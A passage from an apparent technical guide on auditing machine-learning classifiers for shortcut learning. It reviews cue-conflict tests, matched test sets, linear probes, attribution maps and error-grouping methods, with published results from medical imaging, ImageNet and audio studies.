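The spurious score can miss smaller effects because it counts only changes of label. If a cue raises the predicted probability of disease from 0.10 to 0.45 and the threshold is 0.50, the score is zero. The same cue could easily change the label for a patient with mild signs of disease, so it is worth also recording the change in probability for every input.

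Removing the cue can give a different result from adding it. A classifier might treat ink as sufficient evidence of melanoma but still recognise an obvious melanoma without it. Adding ink to benign lesions would expose this shortcut, but removing ink from obvious melanomas might not change the classifier's predictions.

### When the edit itself causes the result

An unrealistic edit can make a classifier seem to use a cue that it ignores. Pasting a cow onto a beach leaves a faint outline around the animal, and saving the new picture compresses it again. Stojnić and colleagues showed that networks can detect such traces. The prediction may therefore change because of the editing rather than the beach. The edit may also cover part of the cow.

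An unrealistic edit can also hide a real shortcut. If the pasted grass doesn't look enough like grass to the network, the prediction may stay the same even though real grass would have changed it. Removing a cue incompletely has a similar effect, as when Clever Hans's blinders were too small to stop him from seeing the questioner.

A few controls help to separate these possibilities:

- Open and save the unedited images with the same software and settings, so that every version has been through the same processing.
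- Cut the cow out and paste it back onto its own background. The prediction should barely change.
- Move the cow to a different meadow. If this does as much damage as moving it to a beach, the background's meaning is probably not the cause.
- Show the edited images to people who know the subject. If a dermatologist can no longer diagnose the lesion, the edit has destroyed the evidence along with the cue.

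Changing the real scene avoids most editing artefacts, which made drawing on actual skin a good design, but it isn't always possible. Nobody can change a patient's age in an X-ray without also changing the bones and organs, so attributes like this usually call for matching or for retraining the model.

### Making the cues disagree

Texture is another cue that is hard to isolate, since every object has some. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) therefore created images in which shape and texture indicated different labels. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. From 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, they made 1,280 images, including the cat with an elephant's skin. The four networks they tested had correctly classified all the source images.

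People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture. The result is usually given as a shape share, which is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either shape or texture.

| Who or what classified the images | Shape share |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
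| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted images | 81% |

For the last row, Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. They kept the same architecture, so the preference for texture must have depended heavily on the training data. Later models have come closer to the human shape share without being trained on repainted images. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape share of 87% for one version of its largest model.

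Several later papers question whether this test measures a preference. One difficulty is that the shape share ignores answers that match neither cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same share as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When standard convolutional networks could choose from all their labels, about three quarters of their answers matched neither cue. They named the shape for only 4% of the images and the texture for 21%.

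The textures were also hard for people to recognise. Kim and colleagues measured how much people agreed with each other, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. People may therefore have preferred shape partly because they couldn't recognise some of the textures.

Style transfer also covers the whole picture, including the background, so texture takes up more space than shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports a test with the background texture masked out. Masking alone raised the shape scores of ordinary networks by about as much as training on stylised images had on the standard test. Because the scores changed this much while the networks stayed the same, they are a poor measure of what the networks have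 learned.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, tried removing one cue at a time. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, and disrupted shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A coarse grid mainly disrupts the overall outline, and a finer one also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel.

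| Share of original accuracy that remained | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without local shape | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Without texture | 80% | – | – |
| Without overall shape | 83% | – | – |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mostly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. However, the two edits were not equally strong. On a sample of ImageNet images, they found that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the finer shuffling left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the pieces meet. The gap between 80% and 28% therefore probably exaggerates how much more the network relies on local shape than on texture.

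The two findings also conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because a network may follow texture when texture and shape disagree, yet do well on shape when texture is removed. An auditor who wants to know how well a network performs without a cue should use a removal test. An auditor worried about a misleading cue should use a cue-conflict test, which shows which cue the network follows when two disagree.

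Kim and colleagues offer a replacement benchmark that measures sensitivity to each cue separately. It has 6,000 images in 20 classes, half of them recognisable mainly by shape (such as clocks) and half mainly by texture (such as strawberries). Each model ranks all its usual labels, and its score depends on how high it ranks the correct one. Human agreement was much better, at 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. But the two halves contain different objects, so a gap between a model's two scores could partly reflect how hard those objects are to recognise.

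### Cue conflicts in models that take instructions

Vision-language models answer written questions about images, so the wording of the question can affect which cue they use. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested current open-weight models on seven conflicts between cues, including one between an object and a misleading word printed over it. Every class appeared equally often in each role, so a preference for dogs, for example, could not be mistaken for a preference for text. They also collected ten human answers for each image.

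People chose the object over the printed word 67.5% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 29.4% to 96.5%. Both extremes came from Qwen3.5 models of different sizes, so a result for one model is evidently a poor guide to others, even in the same family.

Instructions changed some of these preferences much more than others. Telling Gemma-4-12B to go by the text raised its choice of text from 6.6% to 98.7%. Telling it to choose the foreground image over the background image raised the foreground share only from 51.9% to 75.7%, and the same instruction had almost no effect on two of the other three models in the main comparison. An auditor should therefore use the same prompt as the finished product and shouldn't assume that an instruction to ignore the background will work.

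Gavrikov and colleagues also recorded how evenly each model divided its probability between the conflicting answers. Of two models that each choose the foreground in half the images, one may divide its probability about evenly on every image, while the other may give nearly all of it to a single answer each time. A user would see signs of the conflict only in the first model's probabilities.

### Matched test sets

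In a matched test set, the positives and negatives have the same mix of recorded attributes. The auditor sorts people into strata by their combination of attributes and keeps equal numbers of positives and negatives from each. If a stratum has 40 positives and 5 negatives, the auditor keeps 5 of each. Knowing a person's recorded attributes then doesn't help predict their label.

In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) used this method to test whether a computer can detect COVID-19 from audio. By July 2022, they had found 93 papers reporting evidence that it can, 44 of which gave scores above 0.90.

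One study collected recordings from 67,842 people in England who had taken a PCR test, 23,514 of whom tested positive. Participants coughed, exhaled sharply and read a sentence aloud. On a random split of the data, the best classifier had an AUC of 0.846.

Many participants were recruited through the national testing service, where most people took a test because they had symptoms. With this kind of recruitment, the correlation between symptoms and COVID-19 was 0.66, compared with 0.15 in a random sample of a population where 2% were infected. A classifier could therefore do well by using a shortcut, detecting audible signs of any respiratory illness.

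Coppock and colleagues built a matched test set of 907 people with COVID-19 and 907 without, balanced on recruitment channel, ten-year age band, gender and six yes-or-no items, such as cough, sore throat and asthma. The AUC fell from 0.846 to 0.619. The two scores came from classifiers with different training sets, so matching may not explain the whole drop. But the AUC was almost the same (0.621) on a second matched set of people who joined later.

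A low score on matched test data could mean that the classifier ignored a real audible sign of COVID-19 because symptoms were easier to learn. To check this, Coppock and colleagues also trained a classifier on matched data, in which symptoms no longer predicted the label. It scored 0.635 on the first matched test set and 0.604 on the later one. Even without the competing cue, this classifier did not find a strong audible sign of COVID-19, if the recordings contained one.

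Even the remaining score of 0.62 may not come from the disease. Matching balances only recorded attributes, and people with COVID-19 may have differed from those without it in unreported symptoms or in where they made their recordings. Two exploratory analyses suggested that such differences explain part of the score, but they were inconclusive.

What to match on also depends on what the classifier is for. COVID-19 causes coughs, so balancing coughs removes real evidence of infection as well as the effect of recruitment. Coppock and colleagues had a good reason to balance them, because asking about a cough in a questionnaire is cheaper than detecting one with software. The same matching would be too strict for a system meant to replace the questionnaire.

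The matched score also doesn't estimate performance in use, because real patients aren't matched. Coppock and colleagues built a separate test set to resemble the general population, in which 65% of the people with COVID-19 and 20% of those without it had symptoms. The sound classifier had an AUC of 0.733, and a simple model using symptoms and personal details had 0.757. Combining them gave 0.787, so the recordings added some useful information, but much less than one would expect from the score of 0.846.

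Matching uses up data quickly. Two genders and six yes-or-no items give up to 128 strata before age is considered, and any stratum without both positives and negatives contributes nothing. Coppock and colleagues recommend planning for this during recruitment, when a team can still look for the people it needs.

### Encoding an attribute is not the same as using it

An auditor can also look for the attribute inside the model with a linear probe, a single added layer like the one Liu and He used to predict which dataset an image came from. *SHORTKIT-ML* notes that such probes can often recover sensitive attributes, which could be taken as evidence of a shortcut.

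A probe that detects a suspected cue in a network's internal activations shows only that the information is present. Suppose the last layer of an X-ray network contains two numbers, one that tracks fluid around the lungs and one that tracks the patient's age. If the final calculation gives the second number a weight of zero, a probe can still use it to predict age accurately, but that number has no effect on the diagnosis. Age may also be detectable because the disease looks different in older people.

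*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) introduces a way to check whether the information a model encodes about an attribute affects the outcome of interest. The researchers retrain the model many times, varying how much of the attribute its features encode, and see whether the outcome changes too. Their main example was a network that detects fluid around the lungs (effusion), with age as the suspected cue.

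1. Add a second output that predicts age from the same internal features as the diagnosis.
2. During training, multiply the age output's influence on those features by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the features encode age more strongly. A negative one pushes the age information out.
3. Train models with a range of factors and random seeds. Brown and colleagues used 25 factors and five seeds, which gave 125 models.
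4. For each model, freeze the features and fit a new probe for age. The larger the probe's average error, the less age information the features contain.
5. Measure the outcome of interest. Here it was unfairness, meaning how much the rates of true and false positives changed with the patient's age.
6. Calculate the rank correlation between the probe's error and the unfairness. A negative correlation means that models with less age information tend to be fairer, which indicates a shortcut.

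They repeated the test on training data with some patients left out to make the link between age and effusion stronger or weaker.

| Training data | Average age difference between patients with and without effusion | Correlation between probe error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 (p = 0.016) |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 (p < 0.001) |
| Balanced | Close to zero | 0.12 (p = 0.22) |

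The most direct evidence that encoding a cue differs from using it comes from comparing models trained on balanced data with models trained on biased data. Probes predicted age equally well from both sets, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, so the two sets could not have been distinguished by probing alone. The models trained on balanced data were almost perfectly fair, but in those trained on biased data, the odds of a positive result changed by about 47% per decade of age among patients with the same true diagnosis.

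Brown and colleagues also applied the method to a skin classifier that was less likely to detect acne in older patients. Changing how much age information the network encoded had no significant effect on fairness (correlation −0.18, p = 0.07), although a shortcut had seemed likely because acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than other patients and the network encoded age strongly. They suggest other possible causes, such as acne looking different in older people or less reliable labels.

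That negative result is not very secure. The correlation of −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that Brown and colleagues counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data, although the two fall on opposite sides of the usual significance threshold. The acne result is better read as a lack of clear evidence than as proof that age plays no part. Brown and colleagues also say that the method tests whether a shortcut is present and does not measure how strong it is.

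The test can also fail if the retraining hardly changes how much the features encode the attribute, or if some groups are too small to measure fairness reliably. The test's definition of a shortcut is narrower than usual, covering only effects of the attribute that harm fairness without considerably improving performance. For a cue such as a scanner, an auditor could in principle replace the fairness measure with accuracy on images from another scanner.

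Retraining is the main practical obstacle to shortcut testing. A hospital that buys a finished classifier can run the other tests on it with suitable images, but it can't train 125 variants without the developer's code and data. Shortcut testing also assesses a training procedure rather than a particular copy of the model, so the deployed copy still needs its own tests.

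## Searching for cues nobody suspected

An auditor can test whether a model relies on hospital tags by pasting one onto an X-ray, but only if the auditor already suspects the tags. To find an unsuspected cue, the auditor has to start from what the model does and work backwards. Auditors usually use attribution maps for this, and newer methods pool the maps or the errors from many cases. All of these methods can identify possible cues, but none can prove that the model depends on them.

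### How attribution maps work

An attribution map is a picture that scores each part of an input by its supposed importance to the prediction. Other names for it are heatmap and saliency map. The simplest version uses the gradient. For every pixel x, software calculates how much the score F for a chosen label would change if that pixel changed very slightly:

importance of x = |∂F/∂x|

Training a network uses the same kind of derivatives, so one backward pass is enough to score every pixel. Most other common methods build on this idea.

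| Method | How it scores a part of the image |
|---|---|
| Gradient | How much the label's score would change with a tiny change to the pixel |
| SmoothGrad | The average gradient over many copies of the image with random noise added |
| Integrated gradients | The pixel's difference from a baseline image, usually black, times the average gradient on the way from the baseline to the real image |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, but dropping negative signals on the way back through the network |
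| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | A share of the final score, passed back one layer at a time |
| Grad-CAM | Importance in a late convolutional layer, enlarged to the size of the image, which makes the map coarse |

Some methods need no access to the network's insides. They hide parts of the input and record how the output changes.

The methods can disagree even about a trivial model. Suppose brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and every pixel adds 0.1 times its brightness to the score. The gradient is 0.1 for every pixel, but integrated gradients with a black baseline gives 0.09 to a pixel of brightness 0.9 and 0.01 to a pixel of brightness 0.1. The two maps look different, though both are correct. The gradient measures the effect of a small change in brightness, and integrated gradients measures the effect of raising the pixel from black to its actual brightness.

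Auditors like these maps because they work on a finished model and need no retraining, recorded attributes or second dataset. They also seem to need no prior suspicion, since the auditor only has to look at what they highlight.

### The horse and the watermark

In the best-known success, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) found that LRP maps for a classifier that had to tell horses from cars highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class than the other (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026, *Feature salience*). About 20% of the horse training images had a watermark, according to Hinns and Martens (2025) in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*.

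At that rate, an auditor who looks at 14 random horse maps has a 95% chance of encountering the watermark at least once. If the cue appeared in only 1% of the images, the auditor would need about 300 maps for the same chance, and would still have to notice it.

Lapuschkin and colleagues reduced this labour with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). It shrinks the LRP maps to a low resolution and clusters similar ones. A person can then inspect a few clusters instead of hundreds of maps, and can easily notice, for example, a group of horse pictures that all have a hot spot in the same corner.

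The clustering depends heavily on position. Hinns and Martens point out that if the watermark's position varied between images, SpRAy would probably split it into several clusters, one for each position. A cue with no position, such as overall brightness or a compression setting, may not form a recognisable cluster.

### Tests with planted cues

A famous success doesn't show how often the maps fail. Adebayo and colleagues measured this by training networks on a shortcut they had planted. In the main task, the networks sorted X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development. The researchers added one of three cues to the training images for one stage: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. They checked that each network used its cue, trained networks without planted cues for comparison, and repeated the work with knee X-rays and photographs of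 dogs.

They compared maps using a similarity index that gives identical images a score of 1 and unrelated images a score close to 0. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. The ranges below cover four gradient-based methods on the hand X-rays.

| Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on images with the cue, against an ideal map showing only the cue | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
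| Shortcut network against clean network, on images without the cue | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Shortcut network against clean network, on images with the cue | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

When the auditor knows about the tag and picks a tagged image, the maps point to it. They fail on the blur even when the auditor knows about it. The blur result is less secure, because an appendix table gives much higher scores for it (0.49 to 0.92) on what appears to be the same measure. However, Adebayo and colleagues cite a separate 2021 study that also found attribution methods ineffective for cues people can't see.

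The maps also give false positives. Clean networks, which did not use the tag, still produced maps of tagged hands that partly matched the ideal tag-only map, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. On the dog photographs, the clean networks scored 0.73 to 0.81, about as high as the networks that relied on the tag, so an auditor who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which kind of network produced the map.

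An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without one, and a map of an untagged hand can't reveal a tag. The maps from the shortcut and clean networks did differ, in some cases a lot, but maps from two clean networks trained from different random starts may differ too. Without a comparison between clean networks, a similarity of 0.37 is hard to interpret.

Two other types of explanation had the same weakness. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) measures how a label's score changes when the network's internal features move towards a concept, which the auditor defines with a set of example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when Adebayo and colleagues supplied examples of them, but not the blur. The scores for ordinary anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, did not reveal the problem. However, TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the maps.

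Influence functions estimate which training images most affected the result for a given test image. When the test image had a tag, more of the top-ranked training images had one too, but the auditor had to choose a tagged test image first. A common quality measure, the share of top-ranked images that belong to the correct class, improved in the shortcut networks.

ACE, an automated method related to TCAV, cuts images into segments and treats them as candidate concepts, so nobody has to think of the tag beforehand. When Adebayo and colleagues tried it, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

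### What people conclude from explanations

A person might spot something that similarity scores don't capture. Adebayo and colleagues therefore asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on a planted cue. About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told a random half of the participants that the model might rely on spurious signals. Each person rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

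| Median rating | Clean model, not warned | Clean model, warned | Shortcut model, not warned | Shortcut model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only warned participants with TCAV scores clearly rejected the shortcut model. The maps helped somewhat, since people who saw them rated the shortcut model a point lower than people who saw only predictions, even without a warning. But their rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and a team in a hurry would probably not stop a release over it. Seeing influential training images lowered people's rating of the clean model just as much, so the images seem to have made people more doubtful but not more accurate.

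Most participants were not specialists judging images from their own field. A radiologist might find a highlighted hospital tag more alarming than a member of the public would find a highlighted stripe behind a beagle. On the other hand, the planted cues were strong and the participants had no other tasks, which made the search easier than most real audits.

### Maps that follow the picture instead of the model

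Clark and colleagues returned to the watermark, making three versions of a set of 9,600 cat and dog photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about which animal was shown. The third had no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three.

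| Training images | AUC when watermarks go with dogs | AUC when half of each have one | AUC without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks go with dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Half of each have one | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first group of networks had clearly learned the shortcut, and the second group had not. If attribution maps show what a network has learned, the watermark should be prominent in the first group's maps and much less prominent in the second group's.

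With five attribution methods, including LRP with the settings used on the horses, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance whenever a watermark was present. The watermark's presence explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in importance, while whether the network had learned to associate it with dogs explained at most 3%. The area received the most importance in networks trained on images without watermarks.

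The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use a network. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect how much a feature stands out in the test image.

They then reversed the colour coding, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright pixels low ones. The pictures contained the same information, and retrained networks performed much as before. But two of the five methods now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it, and a third gave mostly the same result. The earlier arithmetic shows how this can happen. The pixel of brightness 0.9 becomes 0.1 under the reversed code, and an equivalent network would multiply it by −0.1. Integrated gradients measured from zero now gives it an importance of 0.01 in size instead of 0.09, although the network behaves exactly as before.

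The maps aren't necessarily wrong to highlight watermarks. A network trained with uninformative watermarks may need to process them to subtract them from the fur underneath. Watermarks also slightly lowered the accuracy of the networks that had never seen one, so they did affect those outputs. This defence doesn't help an audit much, because a map can correctly highlight pixels that matter without being evidence of a shortcut, and the auditor needs to tell these situations apart.

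The maps also missed half of the shortcut. In the first set, a missing watermark was evidence for "cat", but the maps gave only about average importance to the empty area where the watermark would have been.

The study tested one type of network and used default settings for the attribution methods. It also used absolute values, which discard whether the watermark counted for or against "dog". Signed maps might have separated the networks better. Even so, the result weakens the lesson people usually draw from the horse example. The LRP map pointed to a watermark that was worth investigating, but it would probably have highlighted a harmless one too.

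### Information that only a machine can read

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) partly answer the pessimism in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, arguing that Adebayo and colleagues' similarity scores are a poor measure of how much information an explanation contains. In one check, they compared ideal heatmaps, designed to expose a shortcut wherever possible, with pure noise. The score for how similar the maps of shortcut and clean networks were on images without the cue was nearly the same for both, at 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise.

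They propose giving the explanations to a second classifier instead. For each planted cue (a square, a stripe or faint noise), they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the second classifier to recognise shortcut networks using explanations from 70 of each, then tested it on the remaining 30 of each. Its test accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 means guessing.

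With integrated gradients, the score was between 0.72 and 0.83 on a dataset of simple flat shapes and at least 0.98 on one of three-dimensional shapes. On the second dataset, the classifier was almost always right even when the image lacked the cue and belonged to a class unrelated to it, although people could see nothing unusual in those maps.

The maps do contain traces of a shortcut, but auditors can't yet use them to find one. Cardozo and colleagues needed to train 200 networks for each cue, which required knowing the cue in advance. A detector that has learned what reliance on squares looks like might not recognise reliance on stripes. The images were also very simple. Their result is a reason to keep developing these methods, but it doesn't show that a person can reliably find shortcuts by looking through heatmaps.

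### Pooling maps by what they show

Pooling many maps can average out noise and reveal patterns that no single map shows. Hinns and Martens pool maps by content, which avoids SpRAy's dependence on position. To build their Segment Attribution Tables, they use a segmentation model to label parts of each image, such as "mane", "hooves" or "watermark". They average the importance of the pixels in each part, then combine the results for each label across images, so a watermark gets a single row even if its position varies.

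They tried this on photographs of people performing six actions, each of which had a typical setting in the training data, such as a rock wall for climbing. They compared a network trained on these photographs with one also trained on photographs of some of the actions in other settings. The person was more important to the second network's predictions in all three classes they examined. But the person was the most important segment in only one of the six tables, so both networks still seem to have relied heavily on the setting.

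The list of segments may leave out the cue the classifier relies on. In another experiment, Hinns and Martens asked ChatGPT for twelve parts characteristic of each class and edited the answers. A list made this way for horses would include the mane but might well omit the watermark. It would be safer to add generic entries such as "text", "border" and "object in the corner", or to run the segmentation model without a list.

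### OSCAR: comparing three networks

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, introduced a method called OSCAR that compares the audited network with two others. It needs a recorded attribute, such as sex, and works as follows:

1. Train a reference network to predict the label from data in which the label and the attribute are balanced. Train an attribute network to predict the attribute from the same data.
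2. Make an attribution map from each of the three networks for every test image. Divide each map into regions and rank them by average importance.
3. Take each region's median rank across all the images, which gives one profile for each network.
4. Calculate how strongly the audited network's profile correlates with the attribute network's after removing what the reference network's profile explains.

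The last step is a partial correlation. If r(T,A) is the correlation between the audited and attribute networks, and R stands for the reference network, it is:

partial correlation = [r(T,A) − r(T,R) × r(A,R)] / √[(1 − r(T,R)²)(1 − r(A,R)²)]

Suppose the audited and attribute profiles correlate at 0.6, which looks suspicious. If the audited profile correlates with the reference profile at 0.8, and the attribute profile correlates with it at 0.75, the numerator of the partial correlation is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0. The similarity of both profiles to the reference therefore accounts for all of the correlation between them.

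This design should remove part of the problem that Clark and colleagues found. All three networks receive the same images, so a bright edge that every map highlights should affect all three profiles and largely cancel out.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on hair colour and gender in CelebA, fluid around the lungs and sex in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. The audited networks were trained on data with very few exceptions, for example 50 in 10,000 celebrity photographs. The partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.97. As the researchers added exceptions, the correlation fell to around zero for the X-rays and became negative for the photographs, while worst-group accuracy rose. A linear probe would not have detected the change in CelebA, because it could predict gender from the features almost equally well in the shortcut and balanced networks (AUCs of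 0.98 and 0.97 for ResNet-50).

OSCAR also maps the regions that contribute most to the correlation. In CelebA, these were mainly in the lower part of the face. When Achara and colleagues reduced the influence of such regions in a ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy rose from 21% to 75%. Shuffled versions of the map left it at 21% on average, which is good evidence that the location mattered. On chest X-rays, where the regions were spread out, the same adjustment raised one network's worst-group accuracy from 26% to 30% and lowered another's from 35% to 33%.

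The p-values for these correlations are probably too small. OSCAR calculates them by shuffling the regions, which treats neighbouring regions as independent, but Grad-CAM maps are so coarse that neighbours usually have similar values. OSCAR also requires images that line up with one another, which is roughly true of portraits, chest X-rays and brain scans but not of holiday photographs.

OSCAR starts from a recorded attribute, so it can't discover an unrecorded one, but it can reveal the visible cue behind the attribute it's given. If the attribute is "hospital" and the map highlights the upper left corner, the auditor knows to look there for a tag.

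### Several shortcuts in one dataset

An average over the whole dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some of the images. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), Achara, Manickam and colleagues therefore calculate the OSCAR correlations separately for each image, producing one map of the regions that support the shortcut and another of the regions that support the task. They then sort these pairs of maps into recurring patterns, usually eight, and allow an image to be a blend of several.

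The patterns can be easier to interpret than a single average. Of the ten most typical images in one CelebA group, nine showed men, eight showed people with blond hair, and the network misclassified nine. Most of the ten showed blond men, whom a network would get wrong if it used gender to predict hair colour.

An auditor can also use the groups to decide which images to check first. Achara and colleagues estimated each group's error rate on half of the test images and used it to rank the other half. On all five datasets, the riskiest 20% contained substantially more than the 20% of errors expected from random selection. Random selection is an easy standard to beat, though, so an auditor should also compare the ranking with one based on the network's own uncertainty, which takes no extra work to obtain.

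Evidence that the maps find the shortcut itself is more mixed. The researchers covered an eighth of each image, choosing the main task regions, the main shortcut regions or random ones. When they used the group maps to choose, covering the task regions lowered accuracy more than random covering did in nine of the ten combinations of dataset and network. Covering the shortcut regions narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups in only three of the ten, and in one of those three, random covering narrowed it almost as much (5.7 points, compared with 5.9). Adjusting features inside the network narrowed the gap more consistently, but it also strengthened the task regions.

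A region of a shortcut map can score highly because the audited and attribute networks both rank it unusually high or because both rank it unusually low, so a bright patch is not always a place the audited network relies on. Like OSCAR, the method requires a known attribute, so Achara and colleagues suggest first using error-group discovery to find candidate attributes.

### Turning explanations into words

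A recent method for sound needs neither a recorded attribute nor access to the classifier's insides. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, find the parts of each clip that matter, describe them in words, and look for descriptions that recur:

1. Divide a clip into pieces of a tenth of a second, silence different combinations of pieces, and record the classifier's output each time.
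2. Fit a simpler model that predicts the output from which pieces were silent. The pieces it relies on most are the important ones.
3. Silence everything except the most important tenth of the clip.
4. Ask six audio-language models, which can describe sounds in text, what they hear.
5. For each of the six, give a language model the descriptions of 30 clips from a class and ask for five concepts typical of that class and not of others.
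6. Keep a concept if at least three of the six models produced it.

They tested the pipeline with five pairs of sounds that often occur together, such as applause and laughter. For each pair, they trained one classifier on target clips that all contained the second sound and another on clips without it. They counted a shortcut as learned if the first classifier did significantly worse when the second sound was missing. The table gives recall averaged over the target class and all the others.

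| Target and planted cue | Recall with the cue | Recall without it | Telling concept in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | "Laughter" |
| Car and male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | "Speaking" |
| Bird and wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog and clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | None, and no shortcut learned |

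The pipeline named the specific cue in three of the four learned shortcuts. For the fourth, it gave only "continuous sound", though an auditor who listened to the clips might well recognise wind. One of the six audio-language models did identify the wind, but the voting rule discarded its answer because the other five had missed it. Voting helps filter out invented sounds, but it can also discard real ones that only the best model detects.

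Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms for classifiers that had not learned a shortcut, but they counted only the planted cue as an alarm. The clean applause classifier produced "beep" and "explosion", either of which might have led an auditor to investigate. The "explosion" was apparently dense applause. The "beep" was probably an artifact of the method, created when the silencing step cut music short.

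Even by the researchers' own count, only six classifiers had not learned a shortcut. Zero false alarms in six is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. The planted sounds also occurred in every target clip, whereas the horse watermark appeared in about a fifth of the horse images. Because step 5 is limited to concepts found in only one class, a cue shared by two classes could be missing from the output.

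### Grouping the errors

Auditors can also find unsuspected cues without using explanations, by looking for kinds of input on which the model does badly. A single label often covers several subtypes that nobody has recorded. Suppose 100 X-rays show a collapsed lung, and in 80 of them a doctor has already inserted a drain. A classifier detects 76 of these 80 but only 8 of the 20 without a drain. Its overall sensitivity is 84%, but for untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis, it is 40%. If the dataset doesn't record drains, auditors can't find the problem by comparing accuracy between the two groups.

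In 2020, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called this hidden stratification and argued that it causes clinically meaningful failures in medical imaging. In the OSCAR paper, Achara and colleagues cite that work among the evidence that networks use chest drains as a shortcut.

The low-tech remedy is to ask a specialist to list the subtypes of each label and mark them in a sample of test images. A radiologist would probably think of treated and untreated patients. The specialist can also look for features the errors share, but should review them mixed with a similar number of correct cases, without being told which are which. If 30 of 40 missed cases have no chest drain, the auditor can't interpret that without knowing how many of the detected cases also lack one.

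A typical automated method takes the network's internal features for each test image, uses them to cluster images with the same label, and reports the clusters with the most errors. Others search through recorded attributes or group images by their features alone. Domino uses a model that represents images and text in the same way, so it can also propose a text description of each group on which the classifier does poorly.

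A computer that searches for groups on which a classifier performs poorly will always find some. If it can use the classifier's errors to define the groups, it can put all the mistakes into one group with an accuracy of zero. The auditor should therefore define the groups on one part of the test data and measure their accuracy on another, as Achara and colleagues did with their shortcut groups.

Error grouping can't find a shortcut that causes no errors in the available data. For example, a classifier that recognised only the source of each image would have made no errors on the COVID-19 data that DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt. Clustering attribution maps might still help, because it also works on correct predictions.

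Finding a weak group also doesn't explain why the classifier does poorly on it. Achara and colleagues note that the group may reflect one visual cue, several cues, or a lack of evidence for the right answer. For example, its pictures may be blurred.

A person has to name the cue behind a group of errors, and the published tests of the newer methods give little direct evidence that people can do this correctly. Achara and colleagues measured how many errors their groups captured and how accuracy changed after an intervention, while Bolaños and colleagues checked whether the output contained the planted cue. Neither result shows that an auditor who didn't already know the cue would identify it. Adebayo and colleagues' study is a reason not to assume so, although it tested explanations of predictions rather than groups of errors.

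A team can run a small version of that study by training a model with a planted cue. It then shows the groups the tool produces to several colleagues who don't know the cue, and shows random groups of the same size to others. If colleagues who saw the tool's groups don't name the cue more often than those who saw random ones, the tool isn't ready to be used to search for unknown cues.

### From a suspect to a confirmed cue

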